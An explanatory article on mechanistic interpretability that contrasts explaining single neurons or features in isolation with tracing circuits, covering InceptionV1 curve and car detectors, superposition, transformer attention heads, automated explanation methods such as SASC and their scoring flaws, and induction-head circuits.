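# Explaining circuits of interacting modules in neural networks, and why modules explained alone can mislead

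## Modules, weights and circuits

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the network's outputs fit the training examples. Engineers choose the network's layout and training procedure but not its weights, and a finished network does not include an explanation of what its parts do. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain these parts by examining the computations inside the network.

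The smallest part that researchers usually study is the neuron. It takes the outputs (the "activations") of neurons in the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which keeps a positive sum and turns a negative one into zero:

$$a_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_i w_{ji}\,a_i + b_j\Big)$$

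A positive weight $w_{ji}$ means that neuron $i$ excites neuron $j$, and a negative weight means that $i$ inhibits $j$. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) compare the weights to the machine instructions of a compiled program. They also point out that researchers can read the sign and strength of every connection in an artificial network directly, whereas neuroscientists work hard to find out even which brain cells connect to which.

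A module is any part of a network that researchers study as a unit, such as a single neuron or a whole layer. A circuit is a set of modules, together with the connections between them, that carries out an identifiable computation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a network's whole computation as a graph of nodes joined by arrows, and a circuit as a part of that graph that contributes to a particular behaviour.

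A researcher can ask what makes a module respond and what it does for other modules, but answering these questions takes different evidence. To answer the first, the researcher runs many inputs through the network, collects those that activate the module most, and describes what they have in common. The result is an isolated explanation, drawn only from the module's own inputs and outputs. SASC, a 2023 method described in the next section, writes such explanations automatically, and the paper that introduced it names circuits of modules as the next thing to explain. To answer the second question, the researcher has to follow the module's connections.

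*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) shows the benefit of tracing the connections between neurons. It gives seven arguments that a family of neurons in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, detects curves. Four concern the neurons' responses. Images that a computer optimises to excite these neurons contain curves, and so do the photographs that excite them most. The neurons also respond to artificially drawn curves. When the researchers rotate a picture that excites one neuron, it gradually stops firing and the detector for the next orientation starts. The other three arguments concern connections. The incoming weights reveal a procedure for detecting curves; the later neurons that use the output detect circles, spirals and curved surfaces; and when the researchers set all the weights by hand, following their own account of the procedure, the handmade neurons behaved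 much like the originals. No explanation of the neurons in isolation could pass that last test, because the word "curves" doesn't specify which weights to set.

Explaining a circuit still requires describing its individual modules. Olah's *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* puts understanding the neurons before understanding the weights between them. A weight of 0.8 between two neurons cannot be interpreted without knowing what the neurons represent. Any mistake in describing the modules therefore carries over into the explanation of the circuit.

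### The car detector in InceptionV1

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so each neuron applies the same weights at every position in the image, to a small window of the previous layer's output. The connection between two neurons is therefore a small grid of weights, for example five by five, with one weight for each relative position. This grid can be viewed as an image. Between an early curve detector and a later one of the same orientation, the positive weights lie along a curve, while the weights along the curve are negative if the orientations are opposed.

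In a layer called mixed4c, somewhat past the middle of the network, Olah and colleagues found a neuron that detects cars. Detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies in the layer before feed it, and the grids show where each part has to be: windows count in favour of a car at the top of the neuron's field of view, and wheels at the bottom. Voss and colleagues displayed the same neuron differently. For each position in the grid they took the weights from all input neurons together and generated an image of what that combination responds to. Window-like shapes appeared above wheel-like shapes. (This is a second view of the same weights, by an overlapping team, and hardly independent confirmation. But it does check that the pattern is no accident of which input neurons the researchers chose to display.)

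"Cars" would be a correct explanation of this neuron in isolation. The weights also show how the network produces the response. From them, we can predict that an upside-down car should excite the neuron less, which we could not predict from the label alone.

In the next layer, explaining a neuron in isolation can mislead. The weights out of the car neuron spread its signal over a number of neurons that mainly detect other things, especially dogs, rather than feeding it into a more refined car detector. Someone who studied one of those neurons alone would see many dogs and some cars among the images that excite it, and might dismiss the cars as noise or look for a visual quality that dogs and cars share. Tracing the connections shows that the network had a clean car signal, separate from dogs, one layer earlier, and that the weights then mixed it in. The mixture is therefore not left over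 from a failure to separate the two. Olah and colleagues suggested that mixing them saves neurons, and that later layers can still recover which one was present as long as cars and dogs seldom appear in the same picture.

Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, make circuits harder to trace. One InceptionV1 neuron, for example, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between meanings, and we can't distinguish them by its value.

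### Features and superposition

The usual way out is to change the unit of study from the neuron to the feature. A feature is a direction in a network's activations that stands for one recognisable property of the input. The activations of a layer with $m$ neurons form a point in an $m$-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a fixed mixture of neurons, with the single neuron as a special case. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write the activation vector as a sum

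$$h = \sum_i f_i\, w_i$$

where $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ on the current input and $w_i$ is its direction.

Deciding which properties count as features is harder. Elhage and colleagues tentatively define them as properties that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. They thought "any function of the input" was too broad, because "cat plus car" would then be as good a feature as "cat". They also thought "any property that people understand" was too narrow, because a network that predicts how proteins fold may depend on chemistry that nobody has described yet. Barez and colleagues add the causal condition that changing a feature's strength must change the behaviour associated with it.

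In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. A space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions at almost right angles grows exponentially with $m$. To see when networks use this, Elhage and colleagues trained very small ones to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and recover them with a ReLU. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

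Suppose each direction in the pentagon has length 1 and one feature occurs alone, at strength 1. The reading is 1 along its own direction, 0.31 along the two neighbouring directions, 72 degrees away, and −0.81 along the two farther ones. The ReLU turns the negative readings into zero. Subtracting 0.31 before the ReLU clears the neighbours as well, but shrinks the true reading to 0.69. When two features that are not neighbours occur together, each lowers the other's reading to 0.19, so the subtraction wipes out both, while the absent feature between them still reads 0.31. If each feature is present on a tenth of inputs, independently of the others, two or more occur together on only about 8% of inputs, which is why sharing dimensions in this way is worthwhile when features are sparse. The stray readings are called interference. Their counterpart in the weights, called interference weights,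 takes up much of the later section on a one-layer language model.

The dog neurons of InceptionV1 are probably an example of superposition, but the evidence is not conclusive. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that polysemantic neurons can also arise when a layer has a dimension for every feature. For example, if two features are represented at right angles in a layer of two neurons, but their directions are rotated away from the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features. The clean car neuron one layer earlier shows that cars and dogs were not entangled from the start, but it does not prove that the next layer had too few dimensions for its features. Barez and colleagues likewise treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, though one with a good deal of indirect support.

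In language models, researchers mostly use a learned dictionary to look for features. The best-known kind is the sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few entries in a long list of directions. Each entry is a candidate feature, which a person or another model then describes in words. But explaining features in isolation leaves the same gap as explaining neurons in isolation. Shi and colleagues stress that the network may never use a feature that words describe well. They report a control by Korznikov and colleagues, in which dictionaries whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard tests.

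### How the parts of a transformer connect

The transformer, the design behind today's language models, routes information differently from InceptionV1. Most circuit studies of transformers use the description from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. That vector is the start of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. A standard layer contains several attention heads, which move information from earlier positions to the current one, and an MLP (a multi-layer perceptron), which transforms information within one position. If $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, then

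$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\big(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\big)$$

where $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ and $\mathrm{MLP}_k$ are what the two parts of layer $k$ added. At the end, one more matrix turns the stream into a score for every possible next token.

The stream only holds the sum. A module reads from the stream by multiplying the stream vector by an input matrix. It writes to the stream by multiplying its own result by an output matrix and adding the product to the stream. The simplest example is an MLP, which computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$, where $W_1$ is the input matrix, $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that acts on each neuron separately, and $W_2$ is the output matrix.

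An attention head has four matrices. Three of them, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, compress the stream vector into a short query, key and value, often of 64 or 128 numbers. The fourth, $W_O$, expands the result back to the width of the stream. Elhage and colleagues observed that these matrices only ever act in pairs, so that two products describe the head completely:

$$W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K \qquad\qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

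Let $x_t$ be the stream at the current position and $x_s$ the stream at an earlier one. The score $x_t^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_s$ measures how well the two match. After scaling, the softmax function turns the scores for all available positions into proportions $A_{t,s}$ that add up to 1. The head then adds $\sum_s A_{t,s}\, W_{OV}\, x_s$ to the stream at position $t$. The QK matrix therefore determines which positions the head takes information from, and the OV matrix determines what it copies from them and writes to the stream.

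One can predict effects of this split from the weights and then observe them in the model's behaviour. In models with a single attention layer, Elhage and colleagues found heads that raise the probability of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The QK matrix links "keep" to "in" and "at", and the OV matrix links "keep" to "mind" and "bay". Nothing in the head links "in" to "mind", so the same head must also favour "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Describing it as a head for idioms with "keep" would be plausible but would miss this error.

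Because all modules share the stream, an early module can affect a much later one directly, across any number of layers in between. The strength of such a link is a virtual weight. If layer 1 writes with the matrix $W_{\text{out}}^{(1)}$ and layer 2 reads with $W_{\text{in}}^{(2)}$, the virtual weights between them are the entries of

$$W_{\text{in}}^{(2)}\, W_{\text{out}}^{(1)}$$

The virtual weight between two neurons is the dot product of the direction the earlier neuron writes along and the direction the later neuron reads along. If the residual stream had three dimensions, the earlier neuron wrote along (2, 0, 1) and the later neuron read along (1, 3, −1), the virtual weight would be 2 + 0 − 1 = 1. When an attention head carries the earlier neuron's output to another position, the head's OV matrix goes between the two vectors in the product. When the receiving module is itself a head,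 the earlier output can enter through its queries, keys or values, which the literature calls composition.

The residual stream is hard to interpret directly, partly because its individual coordinates have no particular meaning. Rotating every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream in the same way changes every coordinate but leaves the model's behavior and the virtual weights unchanged. The stream also has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons using it. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers have 100 times as many neurons writing to the stream as it has dimensions, and the later layers have as many again reading from it. Elhage and colleagues concluded that the stream must carry this information in superposition, and preferred to analyze the connections between modules separately.

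Virtual weights hold only up to a scaling factor, because transformers rescale the stream before each read by an amount that depends on the input. A product of matrices can also trace a signal up to an MLP's nonlinear function, but not through it. This is a serious restriction, since MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and the 2021 work made little progress on them.

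### Links in the weights and links in use

A weight, ordinary or virtual, is the same on every input, but what passes through it depends on the input. Neuron $i$ contributes to neuron $j$ the weight times the activation of $i$, so the contribution is zero when that activation is zero, however large the weight. For a link through an attention head, the amount also scales with $A_{t,s}$, which the model computes afresh for every text. To separate the fixed weights from this input-dependent routing, Elhage and colleagues ran the model once, saved all the attention patterns, and ran it again with those patterns held fixed. In a model made only of attention layers, the output scores are then a linear function of the tokens, so the patterns contain everything about the routing that varied with the input.

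Static links can mislead in two ways. A large weight may join two modules that are never active on the same input, and a link the network relies on may not show up in the weights. Voss and colleagues give an example of the second from InceptionV1, where a boundary detector responds equally to fine texture giving way to coarse and to coarse giving way to fine. The detector receives its input through intermediate neurons. Fine texture excites some of these neurons on one side and inhibits them on the other, and the sides are reversed for the rest. Fine texture two layers back therefore both excites and inhibits the detector, depending on the context. If the weights are multiplied through both steps, ignoring the ReLU in the middle, these contributions cancel and fine texture appears to have no effect on the detector.

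A link measured in use on one input has the opposite weakness, because it may not be used on the next. Barez and colleagues describe two research traditions that deal with this differently. One defines an ability by a set of test inputs and looks for the smallest set of modules that reproduces it. The other traces how features led to the output on a single input. In the cases that follow, researchers measure static links, links in use, or both.

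Researchers usually have to interfere with a link to establish that it matters. In ablation, they set a module's contribution to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and record how the output changes. A large change shows that the network depended on the module for those inputs, but not what the module was passing on.

Patching replaces an activation with its value from a run on another input, such as the same sentence with a different name. Any change in the output must then come from the difference between the two inputs, which makes the result easier to interpret than if the activation were removed outright. Path patching does this for a single connection, so one receiving module gets the replacement value and all the others get the original.

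Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the network computes. Olah and colleagues proposed a demanding test of it, which is that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. An explanation that passes this test may still be incomplete. Barez and colleagues give the example of an MLP that retrieves facts about Paris. An experiment can correctly identify the MLP as a cause of the model's answer without showing whether it is sufficient alone or produces the answer jointly with other mechanisms.

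## Describing a module by the text that activates it

SASC (Summarize and Score) explains a module using only its input text and the number it outputs. *Explaining Black Box Text Modules in Natural Language with Language Models* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the method, defines a text module as any function from text to a single number. Examples include a neuron whose activations are averaged over the tokens of a text, and a statistical model that predicts how one spot in a person's brain will respond to a story.

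SASC runs every distinct three-word sequence from a large collection of text through the module and keeps the 50 that activate it most strongly. It then gives a random 30 of these to a helper language model (GPT-3 in the original experiments), which proposes five candidate explanations of what they have in common.

A language model can find a plausible theme in almost any list of phrases, so the next step tests each candidate on new text. The helper writes ten short texts on the candidate's theme, Text⁺, and ten on unrelated themes, Text⁻. The explanation score is the average difference in the response of the module $f$:

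$$\text{score} = \mathbb{E}\big[f(\text{Text}^{+}) - f(\text{Text}^{-})\big] \quad \text{in units of } \sigma_f$$

Here $\sigma_f$ is the standard deviation of the module's responses over the original collection. Using it makes scores comparable between modules whose responses have different scales.

Suppose the top sequences for a module include "sliced cucumber" and "cut the apples", and two of the candidates are "food preparation" and "fruit and vegetables". The phrases come from one of the paper's examples, but the numbers here are invented. The module's responses have a standard deviation of 0.5. Texts about preparing food get an average response of 3.1 and unrelated texts 2.3, so the first candidate scores (3.1 − 2.3) / 0.5 = 1.6. If texts about fruit and vegetables average 2.7, the second scores (2.7 − 2.3) / 0.5 = 0.8. SASC returns "food preparation" and its score.

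### How well SASC does

To test SASC against known answers, Singh and colleagues built 54 artificial modules, each around a key phrase such as "math" or "sarcasm". A separate model turns the key phrase and the input text into vectors, and the module responds more strongly the closer the two vectors are. SASC recovered the key phrase or an equivalent for 88% of the modules. This rate fell to 67% when the researchers took the word sequences from a randomly chosen dataset, which might contain little relevant text, and to 68% when they added heavy noise to the responses in the first step. Without the step that scores candidate explanations, the rates were 75%, 54% and 46%, so scoring helped most when the responses were noisy.

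The researchers built each of these modules to have a one-phrase explanation, so we can't infer from them how many modules in a real network have one.

Singh and colleagues also tested SASC on real modules from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. An earlier team had used a learned dictionary to find 1,500 directions in BERT's activations, which they called transformer factors, and had described some of them by hand. Compared with the 31 handwritten descriptions, SASC's scored higher in 61% of cases and averaged 1.6, against 1.0 for the handwritten ones.

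This evidence is weaker than it looks. The 61% share is 19 wins out of 31, and chance alone would produce at least that many about one time in seven. SASC's lead in the average comes entirely from two factors; without them, the human descriptions average 1.1 and SASC's average 1.0. SASC also uses this score to choose among its candidate descriptions, while the people who wrote the others did not. Singh and colleagues conclude only that the two kinds of description can be similar in quality, which seems fair.

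Some individual scores are odd enough to be worth a look:

| Human description | Score | SASC's description | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| numerical values | −0.21 | numbers | −0.08 |
| the verb "left", as in leaving | 4.44 | leaving or being left | 0.90 |
| the noun "mind" | 0.77 | thinking, remembering and having memories | 11.19 |
| nouns in a list | −0.83 | aspects of culture, such as art, music and history | 9.83 |

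A description's score depends on what the helper writes when it reads the description, as well as on whether the description is true. The person and SASC agree about the first factor, yet both descriptions score slightly below zero. Both may be wrong, or GPT-3 may have written texts about numbers that contained few numerals. The two descriptions of the second factor mean nearly the same thing, but one scores almost five times as high as the other. In the last row, SASC's full description is a list of nouns. If the helper responded by writing more lists, the person may have been right about the factor, and SASC's description may have scored 9.83 because of those lists rather than because it was accurate.

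Across all 1,500 factors and 13 layers, the average score was 1.77, and scores tended to be lower in later layers. Those layers may respond to things that are harder to describe in a phrase, or that a three-word sequence can't contain.

Singh and colleagues also applied SASC to 1,500 models of single voxels, the small volumes into which a brain scan divides the brain. They fitted these models to recordings of three people who each listened to about 20 hours of spoken stories. The explanations scored 1.27 on average and had more to do with relationships, communication and family than BERT's. When they predicted the recorded brain responses from the explanations alone, the correlation was just 0.03. That is reliably above zero, but so weak that the explanations are at best ideas for further experiments.

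### What the score does not measure

SASC describes only a module's strongest responses. For the InceptionV1 neurons that respond to many dogs and some cars, the summary would leave out the cars if dogs filled the top 50 places. The score would not reveal this omission, because it compares responses to text on the described theme with responses to unrelated text. For a module that responded equally to every kind of cooking, "chopping vegetables" would score as high as "food preparation". The score is lower for a description that is too broad, since some of the text on its theme fails to activate the module, but not for one that is too narrow.

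Three words also don't show where they appear in the document or what came much earlier. A module might respond only near the start of a document, or only when a word repeats one from fifty words earlier, and a list of short phrases would show neither pattern.

The procedure also doesn't examine what other modules do with the output. In an experiment that comes close to this question, Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the BERT factors and checked whether the 25 factors with the largest weights had descriptions relevant to the task. For sorting news by topic, 96% did. For recognising the emotion in a tweet, only 35% did, and the factor with the largest weight in one such classifier had the description "types of road interchanges". The description may be wrong, the classifier may have picked up a coincidence in its training data, or the factor may carry something useful that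 its strongest responses don't show. Finding out would require studying the link between the factor and the classifier. The paper closes by proposing this kind of work, to "explain circuits of modules rather than modules in isolation".

### Neurons in GPT-2

Also in May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI published *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which applied a similar method on a much larger scale. GPT-4 described all 307,200 neurons in the MLP layers of GPT-2 XL, the largest version of a 2019 language model. For each neuron, it read excerpts of text together with the neuron's activations and wrote a short explanation. Then, using only that explanation, it predicted the neuron's activation at every token of other excerpts. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. Researchers call this procedure simulation.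 Unlike SASC, which tests a description on text written to fit it, simulation uses real text.

In its summary of the work, OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8, but that most of those neurons were not very interesting and the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) audited 300 of the neurons with high-scoring explanations. When an explanation implied that a neuron would fire on a word, the neuron fired 64% of the time, and the explanations covered only half of the words on which the neurons did fire. A neuron explained as "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one test sentence but not on "Thursday" in another.

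An explanation can score 0.8 and still often be wrong, because the excerpts used for scoring may not test its false parts. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the explanation "years 2000 and 2001". The scoring set consists of the five excerpts that activate the neuron most and five random ones. The first five all contain "2000", and a random excerpt hardly ever contains "2001", so the false half of the explanation rarely lowers the score.

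They also tested whether changing a neuron affected how the model used the concept in the neuron's explanation. For a neuron said to represent years, they gave the model prompts such as "The year after 2023 is" and patched in the neuron's value from a run with a different year. If the neuron carried the year, the answer should have changed accordingly. Across their tasks they found little or no such effect. The neurons may still play a part, since a concept spread over many neurons could survive a change to one of them. But the result does show that a good description of when a neuron fires is a poor guide to what will happen if someone changes it.

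OpenAI had acknowledged this gap from the start. In its example, a neuron that fires on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might add one to a count of sentences. The explanation and score would be the same in either case, and only the neuron's connections to later modules would show the difference. OpenAI, too, said the eventual goal was to explain whole circuits.

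### One neuron, three meanings

An explanation can also depend on which texts the researcher searched. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT's final layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a set of questions on the website Quora were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described events and began with a date. In the top sentences from novels, characters pulled a document from a briefcase, a business card from a pocket or a walkie-talkie from a coat. A researcher who searched only one of these datasets would have found a clear explanation and felt confident in it.

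Neuron 221 was typical. Across four datasets, the researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. Annotators also looked at the top ten sentences for each of 25 neurons and, as a control, each of 33 random directions in the same space. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the neurons and 82% of the random directions, compared with 14% for ten sentences picked at random. A direction can therefore look just as meaningful as a neuron even when there is no reason to think the network uses it.

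This happens partly because BERT places sentences with similar content close together, so the sentences farthest out in any direction tend to be similar. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so a different group of similar sentences lies farthest out in each. The annotators' readiness to see patterns probably added to the effect. Bolukbasi and colleagues did find some directions along which certain words became steadily more or less frequent in all four datasets, so not every pattern is an illusion. They advised checking an explanation on several datasets before believing it.

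SASC's scoring step gives some protection here, because the helper's texts don't come from the original collection. But it can't recover a meaning that the collection never suggested. The drop from 88% to 67% with a randomly chosen dataset shows the same dependence on the collection for modules whose meaning was known.

### Descriptions by the million

In 2025 and 2026, researchers mostly described features from sparse autoencoders, the learned dictionaries of the previous section. One dictionary can hold hundreds of thousands of features. The standard procedure comes from Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They recorded each feature's activations over ten million tokens, then had a language model describe the feature from 40 short excerpts with the active tokens marked. At their prices, a million descriptions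 cost about $200.

Detection and fuzzing are simpler tests that can replace simulation, which takes a lot of compute. In detection, a second model is given the description and predicts whether a whole excerpt activates the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in the excerpt are marked, and the model predicts whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. Fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with human ratings of the same descriptions, and detection scores had one of 0.59.

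Paulo and colleagues also measured the drawbacks of summarising only the strongest responses, as SASC does. Descriptions based on top examples were concise and specific but failed on weaker activations, while descriptions based on the whole range covered more but were sometimes too vague to be useful. Current practice often mixes the two. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, the explaining model receives up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the activation range. Two language models each write descriptions and test the other's, partly on excerpts where the feature is inactive but a similar one is active. Other recent systems let the explainer run experiments. *SAGE* (2025) divides the work among GPT-5 agents that propose explanations, design tests, analyse the results and review them, and *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery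 in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a similar loop of hypothesis, test and refinement.

Some features are hard to describe by the text that activates them because those texts have little in common. Paulo and colleagues found one in the model Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation. A description based on its input text scored only 0.6 on detection, little better than guessing, although the feature's effect on the output was easy to describe. They therefore added a test that raises a feature's activity and checks whether the description fits the text the model then writes. This test goes beyond explaining the feature in isolation because it measures the feature's effect on the model's output, but it doesn't identify the modules between the feature and the output.

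Researchers disagree about how far to trust the scores. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the dataset, the random sample of examples, the explaining model and the wording of the explanation. Together, these choices affected the scores more than the type of dictionary did, although comparing dictionaries is one of the main uses of such scores. With simulation, detection and a third test, the ten best features on one random sample did not reliably overlap with the ten best on another. Detection was the most stable test overall, and fuzzing was unreliable throughout, even though it agrees well with human raters.

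Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found a fault in the fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website of feature descriptions. The software that builds the tests marks about 3.6 tokens per excerpt where the feature is inactive and 1.9 where it is active. A rule that only counts marks, given how many the inactive excerpts get, was right 97% of the time without using any description. Language models that read the descriptions were right 84% of the time. Much of a high score could therefore come from how the test was built. But the descriptions do contain information. On text without such cues, one scoring model's predictions had a correlation of 0.33 with the true activations when it read the right description, and 0.01 when Chen shuffled the descriptions.

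So we can learn fairly little about a single feature from its score, but the descriptions are still useful in bulk. Van der Ben and colleagues criticize them but call them the most scalable approach available, since tests that intervene in the model can't yet be run on millions of features. The descriptions work best when the question is about text. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites work by Movva and colleagues in which a feature for "mentions being surprised or shocked" predicted which news stories readers engaged with, and one for food safety predicted low restaurant ratings. Findings like these require knowing only what activates the feature, and anyone can check them against the texts.

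The text that activates a module is not enough to answer questions about the whole network. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) have started to include a feature's connections in its description. But automatically describing an arbitrary circuit was still an open problem when Feldhus and Kopf (2025) surveyed the field in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*. The best-known circuits in their survey were traced and labelled by hand.

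## Two attention heads that together continue a repeated pattern

One circuit that researchers traced by hand makes a transformer repeat what came earlier in a text. If "Dursley" followed "Mrs" near the start, the circuit raises the probability of "Dursley" the next time "Mrs" appears. Elhage and colleagues found it in a model with two attention layers and no MLPs.

The circuit consists of two heads in different layers. The earlier one, a previous-token head, attends from each token to the one before it and writes a copy of that token at the current position. The later one, the induction head, uses these copies to attend to positions whose preceding token matches the current token, and it copies the tokens at those positions to the output. At the second "Mrs", it attends to "Dursley", which followed the first "Mrs", and copies it to the output.

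This works for any pair of tokens. When Elhage and colleagues gave the model a random sequence of tokens three times in a row, the induction heads still attended to the right earlier tokens, even though knowing which words usually follow others could not have helped.

### Three kinds of composition

In composition, a later head uses what an earlier head wrote. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) defines three kinds by which of the later head's matrices reads from directions that the earlier head has written to. The query matrix does so in query composition, the key matrix in key composition, and the value matrix in value composition.

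Query and key composition change where the later head attends, while value composition changes what it copies. For example, two previous-token heads that combine through values move information two positions forward, as a single head attending two tokens back would. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head. They found that these pairs contributed little in their two-layer model, whereas the induction circuit depends on key composition.

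Let $e_s$ be the stream at position $s$ before either head has acted, and suppose that the earlier head attends only to the preceding token. It changes the stream at $s$ to $e_s + W_{OV}^{(1)} e_{s-1}$. If the query at the current position $t$ uses only the current token, the later head's score for position $s$ is

$$e_t^{\top} W_{QK}^{(2)}\big(e_s + W_{OV}^{(1)} e_{s-1}\big) = e_t^{\top} W_{QK}^{(2)}\, e_s \;+\; e_t^{\top}\big(W_{QK}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)}\big)\, e_{s-1}$$

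The term with $e_s$ compares the current token with the token at position $s$, and the term with $e_{s-1}$ compares it with the token at position $s-1$. In the second term, the product $W_{QK}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)}$, which contains the virtual weights between the two heads, determines which pairs of tokens count as a match. In an induction circuit, this product should give a high score when the two tokens are the same.

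### The sequence A B C A

Take a residual stream with six dimensions. Dimensions 1 to 3 hold the current token (A, B or C), and dimensions 4 to 6 are empty until the earlier head copies the previous token into them. Writing $I$ for the three-by-three identity matrix, the two heads and their product are

$$W_{OV}^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ I & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad W_{QK}^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & I \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad W_{QK}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

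The product gives 1 when the current token equals the token before $s$, and 0 otherwise. Nothing precedes the first A, so assume that the earlier head adds nothing there. (Real models usually have a special token at the start of the text.) From the last A, the later head then scores and attends to the four positions as follows:

| Position | Token | Dimensions 1–3 | Dimensions 4–6 | Score | Attention |
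|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 | 0.175 |
| 2 | B | 0 1 0 | 1 0 0 | 1 | 0.475 |
| 3 | C | 0 0 1 | 0 1 0 | 0 | 0.175 |
| 4 | A | 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 | 0 | 0.175 |

The softmax gives B a share of $e^1/(e^1+3)$ of the attention. If the later head's OV matrix copies dimensions 1 to 3, the head contributes 0.475 to B, 0.35 to A (which occurs twice), and 0.175 to C, so B is only slightly ahead. Multiplying the later head's QK matrix by five raises B's share of the attention to 98%.

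Without the earlier head, dimensions 4 to 6 stay empty and all four scores are 0, so the later head gives each position a quarter of its attention. It contributes 0.5 to A and 0.25 each to B and C, and therefore favours A over the correct continuation, even though its own weights have not changed.

### What each head looks like alone

The previous-token head's main use can be to supply information to the later layer. Explaining the head alone could miss this. The explanation might correctly say that the head attends one token back and copies what is there, but leave readers to guess that it helps predict the ends of common phrases, such as "York" after "New". In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer attention-only model to label a picture by copying the label of a matching picture earlier in the sequence. When they cut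 the first-layer heads' direct route to the output but left the second layer's attention and values unchanged, accuracy fell by 0.01 percentage points.

We can learn more from the induction head alone, because its attention pattern shows which earlier token it copies. But the texts that activate it most may have nothing in common except repetition, and the three-word sequences that SASC uses are mostly too short to contain any. Its weights can also mislead when examined alone. In the A B C A example, applying the induction head's QK matrix to the original tokens gives 0 for every pair, which suggests that the head attends equally to all tokens. The matches appear only after multiplying by the earlier head's OV matrix.

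Some methods that run the model can miss this link too. Elhage and colleagues warn about methods that use gradients, which measure how much the output would change if an activation changed slightly. When an induction head already gives nearly all its attention to one position, a small change in that position's key hardly changes the output, so these methods assign little importance to the token before that position, even though that token determined the match.

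Two heads that behave identically can also belong to different circuits. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes evidence of another mechanism in GPT-2, where the residual stream contains information about each token's position. An earlier head attends from the current token to its previous occurrence and copies that position. The induction head then uses query composition to attend to the next position. In A B C A, the last A would receive "position 1" from the first A, and the induction head would attend to position 2. An explanation based only on where the induction head attends would be the same for both mechanisms.

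### The composition score

Elhage and colleagues proposed a composition score to find linked heads from the weights, without running the model. For key composition it is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)} \rVert_F \, \lVert W_{OV}^{(1)} \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert M \rVert_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $M$. For query composition, the transpose of $W_{QK}^{(2)}$ takes its place, and for value composition $W_{OV}^{(2)}$ does. In the example all three norms are $\sqrt{3}$, so the score is $\sqrt{3}/3$, or 0.58. If the earlier head wrote only to dimensions that the later head's keys did not read, the score would be 0. Random matrices also overlap somewhat (for six-by-six matrices the score is about 0.41), and the researchers subtracted this expected amount.

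A software bug partly explains why the only significant scores in the two-layer model seemed to be for key composition between the previous-token head and the induction heads. To save time, the code reordered the matrices in the product, which is safe when computing eigenvalues but not when computing the norm used for these scores. The incorrect scores happened to be high for induction circuits and low for other kinds of composition. In the corrected diagram, the link to the previous-token head is as important as before, but two of the induction heads also depend on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

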